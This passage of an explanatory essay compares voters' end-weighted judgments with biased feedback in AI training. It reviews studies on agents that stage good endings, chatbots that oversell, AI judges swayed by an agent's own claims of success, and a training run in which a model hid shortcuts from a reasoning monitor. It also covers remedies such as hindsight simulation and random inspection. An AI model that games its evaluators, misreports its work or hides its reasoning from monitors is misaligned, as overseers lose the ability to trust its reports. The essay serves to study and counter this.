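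People weren't better informed about the recent past either. On unemployment, 60% were right about the trend over Obama's whole time in office and 47% about the past year. But on economic growth, 28% were right about the longer period and 41% about the past year.

This is a fair objection to the idea that voters care only about the short term, but the survey took place eight months before the election, and earlier studies had found that growth in the last six months matters most.

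### Voters with a reason to count every year

In a real election, it is hard to say how much weight each year deserves. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, avoided this problem by having people judge incumbents in simple games. They told participants to weigh all of the incumbent's performance equally and gave them an incentive to do so, which made any extra weight on the ending a mistake.

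They ran three experiments and found a bias in each:

- Participants who learned of the election when it was close gave more weight to recent performance than those who learned of it further ahead.
- A lottery that had nothing to do with the incumbent, but affected how well participants did, influenced their choices.
- Rhetoric could make participants give more weight to recent performance.

The incentives may have weakened these biases, but they didn't remove them. The effect of early notice suggests that people judge overall performance better when they know early that they will have to. The effect of rhetoric suggests that an incumbent may be able to exploit a good final year without having planned it. Talking about that year may be enough, much as a coding agent's list of completed items draws attention away from what it skipped.

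### Do incumbents take advantage?

Politicians have a strong incentive to favor growth in the election year over growth in earlier years. Suppose voters give the election year three times the weight of each earlier year, roughly the ratio in Lenz's poll. A government with growth of 1%, 1%, 1% and 3% then scores 12, while one with 3%, 3%, 3% and 0% scores 9, even though its total growth is higher (9 points against 6). An incumbent could give up two points of earlier growth for one extra point in the election year and still score higher. Maclay cites research suggesting that voters who based their votes on all four years would have chosen a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000.

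Economists call it a political business cycle when incumbents steer growth or unemployment to suit the election calendar, and a political budget cycle when they do this with spending, taxes or borrowing.

The best-known suspected example is Richard Nixon, who in 1971 and 1972 pressed Arthur Burns, the head of the US central bank, to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. Nixon won by a landslide, and critics blamed the policy for high inflation in the following years. If they are right, the policy improved voters' opinion of Nixon but left them worse off overall, although he might have won without it.

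American incomes have also grown faster in presidential election years than in other years, by an average of 1.5 percentage points from 1947 to 1977 and 1.4 points in the decades after that. These averages cover few elections, so they are weak evidence of manipulation. Democratic presidents have also presided over stronger growth, but it came mostly outside election years, when it does less to win over short-sighted voters.

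Budgets provide much more data, but the reviews conflict. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, pooled 1,198 estimates from 88 studies and found that spending and debt rise around elections while revenue falls. The effects were small but remained after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results. Mandon and Cazals (2019) analysed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but clearer evidence that researchers selectively report such manipulation. An earlier version of their review, *Political Budget Cycles*, used a larger set of studies and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, though much less than scholars claim. The results evidently depend on which studies a reviewer includes and how they correct for bias.

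The average may also hide differences between countries. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes* covers 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005 and finds that elections hardly affect fiscal policy in most of them. The exceptions include both young and established democracies. In those countries, election-motivated policies won votes for the governing parties, but fairly few.

The cycles could be small partly because the gain is so small. Many people vote for the same party whatever the economy does, and polarisation has made the economy matter less to votes. Some exploitation also wouldn't show up in these figures. A government could move money from sewers to town squares without changing its total spending, which would be reallocation in the sense used here. It could also leave the budget unchanged and talk about the latest good news.

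### What politicians believe about voters

In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 elected members of Canadian local governments over three years, asking them to imagine a major bridge in very poor condition. The politicians could vote for quick repairs that would last 10 years, or for a new bridge that would last at least 60 but disrupt traffic for five years. Only the repairs would be finished before the next election.

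The researchers found no evidence that politicians closest to an election were the keenest on repairs, as we would expect if elections make politicians short-sighted. But politicians who thought voters focus on the long term were more willing to build the new bridge. About 48% leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term and 35% towards the long term, so many politicians don't hold the view of voters that would tempt them to exploit an ending heuristic.

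The severity of the disruption the researchers described had a larger effect on support for the new bridge among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted. This fits the idea that politicians respond to how they think voters will judge them. But the link between beliefs and choices is a correlation, and politicians who already want a new bridge may like to think that voters will approve. The vote was also hypothetical, and politicians might have given more weight to the next election in a real one.

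### Could the voters be right?

On a rival account, voters have good reason to look mainly at the last year. They are choosing who should govern next, and a government's competence changes as ministers change and leaders gain experience or run out of ideas. Suppose 70% of a government's competence carries over from one year to the next, and yearly growth is mostly luck. The best forecast of next year's competence then weights the four years of the term, from first to last, at about 14%, 19%, 28% and 39%. If competence never changed, each year would get an equal weight of 25%.

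This account can even explain spending before elections. If a competent government can afford a visible boost more easily than an incompetent one, the boost is evidence of competence. Voters who reward it aren't being fooled, although the money may still be wasted.

Healy and Lenz's results are hard to explain entirely in this way. Lenz's poll asked how the economy had been since 2008, so how well a year predicts the future was irrelevant. Voters also say they want to weigh the years almost equally. If people in the graph experiments had considered the last year better evidence, they would have had reason to keep giving it extra weight after seeing the total. Players in the games of Huber and colleagues had no such reason for unequal weights, since the rules required equal ones.

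But rating a past economy differs from choosing a president. Some of the weight real voters put on the election year could still reflect sensible forecasting, and these experiments can't measure how much.

### What carries over to trained agents

The weak evidence from budgets offers little reassurance about AI training, because a trained agent gets far more practice than a politician. The United States has held 20 presidential elections since the Second World War, and a president can now seek re-election only once. By comparison, the simulated robot that learned to do backflips received 900 human judgments.

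The number of trials also affects what a biased judge rewards. Lenz argues that whether the economy is rising or falling in a particular year is mostly chance, so voters who go by the election year are choosing almost at random. If the short recession of 1980 had come a year earlier or later, Jimmy Carter might have beaten Ronald Reagan. Luck of this kind averages out over thousands of rated episodes, so the same bias toward the ending could teach a robot to neglect the first three rooms.

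Politicians can work out in advance how voters judge and exploit it, whereas a simple robot has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. But politicians usually want things besides votes, and some of those who chose the new bridge probably just wanted a good bridge. When a policy learns only from ratings, its training rewards nothing else that could compete with getting high ratings.

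Timing is also much easier for most agents than for politicians. Nixon had to lean on the head of the central bank, and economic policy takes months to work. A cleaning robot can do the living room last, and a coding agent writes its own final message. Some agents can also decide when the ending comes, like a prime minister who calls an early election while the polls are good. Meta's chatbot similarly learned to say goodbye too soon. If a developer cuts clips at random, though, the robot has less control over the ending than any politician.

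Incumbents also have rivals who will remind voters of a terrible second year, and a press that reported on that year at the time. This protection is imperfect, since Lenz blames much of the problem on the media's focus on recent figures. But a government can't easily claim that unemployment was low in a year when the press reported that it was high. A coding agent usually has no opponent, and its report may be the only account of the work that the user reads.

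## Can feedback be collected so that staging does not pay?

Changing how feedback is collected can make staging less rewarding, up to a point. Developers can change how people judge, when they judge, what they see and what a learner infers from their ratings, and several of these changes have worked in tests. But nobody seems to have tried any of them on a policy that had learned to exploit a peak or an ending. In theory, the most promising approach is to inspect a random sample of the work after the agent finishes, because the agent can't polish only the inspected parts if it doesn't know which parts those will be.

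### Changing how people judge

The easiest remedies target the first link, the habit of judging by peaks and endings. In the experiments for *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, people compared two short videos side by side. The videos looped endlessly with no time limit, so raters could review every part many times. The researchers hoped this would partly offset the peak-end rule, but they did not measure whether it did. Looping should help raters who missed or forgot the middle, but it won't help those who remember the middle and discount it. It is also less practical for long tasks, since few raters would watch forty minutes of cleaning twice.

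A total may work better, since voters stopped giving the last year extra weight once they saw growth over the whole term. A developer could ask raters to grade each room separately and let a computer add up the grades.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's judgments themselves fit one of two models, summed reward or regret. Neither model gives a moment extra weight for being striking. Participants learned the point values in a delivery game and then chose between pairs of clips.

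They tried three methods:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret. Among 124 people, choices moved clearly towards whichever number was on display. But this requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need raters.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. There were only ten people in each group, but the choices fitted the taught model significantly better than those of an untrained group.
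- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved choices slightly towards summed reward. The second had no significant effect.

Training is the most practical of these for a serious project, but it carried over only partly to new material. When people trained on the delivery game went on to judge a spaceship game with different rewards, those who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so, but the judgments of those who had learned to calculate regret fit the regret model no better than untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. This group reported more trouble focusing and following the method. Training in regret also had less room to help, because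 untrained people already judged roughly by regret.

Judgments that fit a model better don't always produce a better reward, either. In the delivery game, rewards learned from people trained to add up points led to worse behaviour than rewards learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the summed-reward model, under which several different rewards can be equally consistent with the same choices.

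The study did not measure peak or ending biases, so it is only indirect evidence that training would reduce them. Its raters also had a list of values for everything that could happen, including the penalty for each move. Without such a list, someone watching a cleaning robot has to decide how bad a dusty shelf is before they can add up a score.

### Changing when people judge

A rater who learns how things turned out is harder to fool with a promise. *RLHS* describes a training method built on this idea, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works in four steps:

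1. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A separate model simulates what happens next. The television might turn out to lack the 8K screen that the user needed.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the chatbot.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings.

Someone who rates a conversation right after it ends has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot's claims shape that prediction, so overselling raises the rating. The simulator in step 2 works from the facts about the product and ignores the conversation, so overselling can't improve the simulated outcome. The researchers argue that this holds even when the simulator makes mistakes, because nothing the chatbot tells the user can affect those mistakes.

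During training, language models simulated the users and evaluators. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person saw a list of products with hidden features, had to find one with a particular feature, and could question a chatbot before deciding. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase had the feature, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

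The study scored the true value of each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
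| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row could not tell the two chatbots apart. On average, the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing.

This is the strongest human evidence for any of the remedies, but shopping suits the method unusually well. The simulator only had to look up whether a product had a feature. To simulate an owner's evening in the cleaned flat, it would need information about the clutter behind the sofa. If it worked from the final frame, it would predict a happy owner. A robot could also exploit a fixed error in the simulator, even if it couldn't change the simulator. If the simulated owner never moves the sofa, the robot could leave clutter behind it without being penalized.

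Simulated hindsight also gives the episode a new ending. In shopping, the outcome is most of what matters, so a rater who judges mainly by it does little harm. But if a robot scratched the floor while getting a flat spotless, showing the rater a simulation of a pleasant evening there could make them even less likely to think about how the robot did the work.

### Changing what the judge sees

Many developers now use AI models to judge computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight to London. A final message that the booking succeeded doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date.

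The table compares judges that received only the last screenshot with judges that received screenshots from the whole process. It gives their precision, the share of runs they judged successful that really were.

| Judge | Web tasks: last screenshot → all | Desktop tasks: last screenshot → all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% → 72.1% | 46.3% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 64.5% → 26.2% | 41.5% → 26.8% |
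| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 64.1% → 25.4% | 37.3% → 20.0% |

On desktop tasks, more than half of the runs that GPT-4o accepted had failed when it judged from only the last screenshot. When it judged from the full process, about a quarter had failed. But the Qwen models judged far worse with the full process, probably because they had little training on long series of detailed images. After Sun and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 860 of GPT-4o's evaluations, its precision with the full process rose to 71.6% on web tasks and 73.9% on desktop tasks.

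When the specially trained model was the judge, the agent's success rate in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 34.8%. With the untrained 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, the rate fell to 11.6% under the same training method.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges often accept incomplete tasks, a problem that extra screenshots don't fix. People read 1,019 runs in full and labelled each one a success or failure. The researchers then asked 27 AI models to judge the same runs from the last five screenshots and the agent's text, which recorded its reasoning and actions at every step. The best model was right 89.7% of the time. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all the models' errors and was the most common error for every model.

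To find out what the judges relied on, the researchers removed parts of the input:

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the first screenshot and the last two instead of the last five | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, so changing the screenshots had no more effect than chance. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen also had little effect. The judges mostly relied on the agent's account of its work, so they often passed failed runs that ended with a confident claim of success.

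The text is still useful, since accuracy fell without it. But the agent writes it, so a policy trained on these verdicts could raise its reward by writing a more convincing account of its work, just as a coding agent can by listing files it never opened. A record made by the software would be safer, for example a log of every file the agent opened or the contents of a database after it finished.

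The two studies differ on how much extra screenshots help. The judges in *OSReward* saw at most sixteen screenshots, and some runs had a hundred steps, so the decisive screenshot may often have been missing. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different judges. Even in *SEAgent*, GPT-4o gained only four points on web tasks, so a developer can't assume that more screenshots will improve the verdict.

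Adding judges doesn't help much either. A majority vote among the best three scored about one point higher than the best single judge, because the three tended to be wrong about the same runs. On 284 especially deceptive runs, the best judge scored 69.7%, about what it would have scored by calling every run a failure. People had disagreed about many of these runs too. The human labelling took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes for each run in the final set, so few developers could do it for everything they train on.

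### Keeping the bias out of the learned reward

Some remedies accept biased ratings and try to stop the bias at the second link, where a reward model learns from them. Cutting short clips at random already does some of this for endings. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons along with choices. In 350 comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road vehicle, raters picked the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model was trained to predict both the choice and the reasons.

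The researchers also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages the reward model from giving rewards that are very large or change sharply from one step to the next. The table shows how often the trained vehicle reached its goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its path without knowing which policy produced it. The learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2, supplemented an ordinary task reward.

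| Reward model learns from | Success (weight 0.1) | Preferred (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Preferred (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices with smoothing | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with smoothing | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but smoothing alone did about as well or better in most columns, and it requires no extra work from the raters. Smoothing is also the more interesting idea for peaks, because an additive reward can greatly overvalue a striking step and a smoothing penalty would discourage such a spike. But it would also discourage a large penalty for the single step in which a robot breaks a vase. Nayak and colleagues tested neither case, and they used only four test scenes and three annotators, so the ranking of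 the methods could easily change.

Asking raters for their reasons could at least help a developer notice a bias. If raters marked the moment that decided their choice, and most marks fell in the last ten seconds, the developer would know to check the middle. But people don't always know why they chose. Outcome bias appears even in people who say outcomes shouldn't count.

A more ambitious approach is to model the rater. Lang and colleagues ask what a learner could infer if it knew exactly what raters believe about the things they can't see. Ordinary RLHF treats a rating as the value of what happened, whereas their learner treats it as the average value of everything the rater thinks might have happened, and looks for values that would produce the observed choices.

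They tried this with simulated raters in four cases, two with the hidden error message described earlier and two with a similar software installation. In all four, ordinary RLHF failed to learn the best policy. Taking the rater's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three cases, although they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

The method can fail even with perfect knowledge of the rater and unlimited ratings. Suppose the bedroom is never on camera, and the rater thinks a tidy living room means a 50% chance of a clean bedroom. A score of 10 for a tidy living room could be the average of 20 for a clean bedroom and 0 for a dirty one, or of 0 for a clean bedroom and 20 for a dirty one. The learner can't determine from the ratings which values the rater holds, and in the second case the robot should leave the bedroom dirty.

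Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much stays undetermined. If G gives the true value of every trajectory, the ratings fit another set of values equally well when it has the form

G + G′ + c

Here c is any constant, and it doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ is any set of values that the learner could build from rewards for single states and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes. If the only such G′ is zero everywhere, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, and a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values. Otherwise, the learner has to guess which of the rewards that fit the ratings is correct. In one of their examples, some of these rewards lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

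If a rater sees the middle but gives it little weight, the ratings are easier to correct in principle, because a learner that knows the weights can divide them out, but this takes a lot of data. In the ten-step model, an early room has a weight of 0.04, while the last room has a weight of 0.64 when it is also the peak. The early room therefore affects the rating one-sixteenth as much, and with equal noise the learner needs about 256 times as many ratings to measure it as precisely as the last room.

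Showing the rater the bedroom some of the time would be simpler. Lang and colleagues mention a mix like this, with a few expensive evaluations of everything that happened and many cheap ones based on what raters normally see.

### Every check can become a target

Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, including whatever passes a new check. If the developer adds a photo of the bedroom, for example, the robot may learn to tidy only the part that the photo shows.

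Google ran into a version of this by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

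If those features reasonably indicate how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, but a developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

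Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI rewards admissions of failure, which at least encourages the model to disclose a problem instead of hiding it.

Some kinds of inspection may still work despite the accident. The penalty applied to a description of the work, which takes almost no effort to change. If an inspector runs a finger along a shelf, dusting it may be the easiest way to pass. A new check helps when real work is the easiest way to satisfy it, but backfires when the policy can satisfy it by changing only what the inspector sees.

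### How many steps need checking?

The ten-step model can show how much inspection would be enough. Without checks, the robot in that model puts nearly everything into the last room, and average quality falls from 1 to 0.49.

Suppose the developer adds random spot checks. After the robot finishes, an inspector visits a randomly chosen share p of the first nine rooms. For each inspected room with a quality below 1, the developer subtracts F × (1 − quality) points from the score.

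Starting from even effort, the robot could move a little effort from the kitchen to the last room. This lowers the kitchen's quality by 0.01 and raises the last room's by almost 0.01. The rater's score rises by about 0.64 × 0.01 − 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.006, while the expected deduction is p × F × 0.01. Neglecting the kitchen therefore stops paying when

p ≥ 0.6 / F

Each further shift gains less, so a deduction large enough to prevent the first small shift also prevents bigger ones. The 0.6 is the combined weight of the peak and the ending. It doesn't depend on the number of rooms, so a hundred-room job requires checking the same share of rooms as a ten-room job, which means ten times as many rooms. If a rater gives the peak and the ending a combined weight of only 0.1, the required share is 0.1 / F.

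| Deduction per missing point (F) | Share to check if peak and ending weigh 0.6 | Share to check if they weigh 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.5% |

Checking fewer rooms still helps a lot. With the strongly biased rater and F = 1, checking 30% of the rooms instead of 60% leaves the average quality at 0.97. Checking 10% leaves it at 0.78, far better than 0.49.

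As the table shows, larger deductions allow fewer inspections, but they also make learning noisier. Checking 10% of rooms with F = 6 gives a neglected room the same expected deduction as checking 60% with F = 1. However, the variance is 13.5 times as high, because the room usually goes unchecked and occasionally receives a large deduction. The robot would need about 13.5 times as many episodes to learn the expected deduction equally well. This matters less if training takes many thousands of episodes anyway.

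The calculation also assumes that the inspector measures quality correctly. If inspectors overlook half of the problems, the developer has to check twice as many rooms or double the deduction. If they notice only rooms with quality below 0.5, the robot can bring the first nine rooms to exactly 0.5 and spend the rest of its effort on the last one, for an average of 0.73. If the robot can fool inspectors in every room with less effort than cleaning takes, no number of checks will make it clean the rooms.

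Finally, the robot must not be able to predict which rooms the inspector will visit. If the inspector always visits the kitchen, the robot does best by cleaning the kitchen and the last room and neglecting the other eight.
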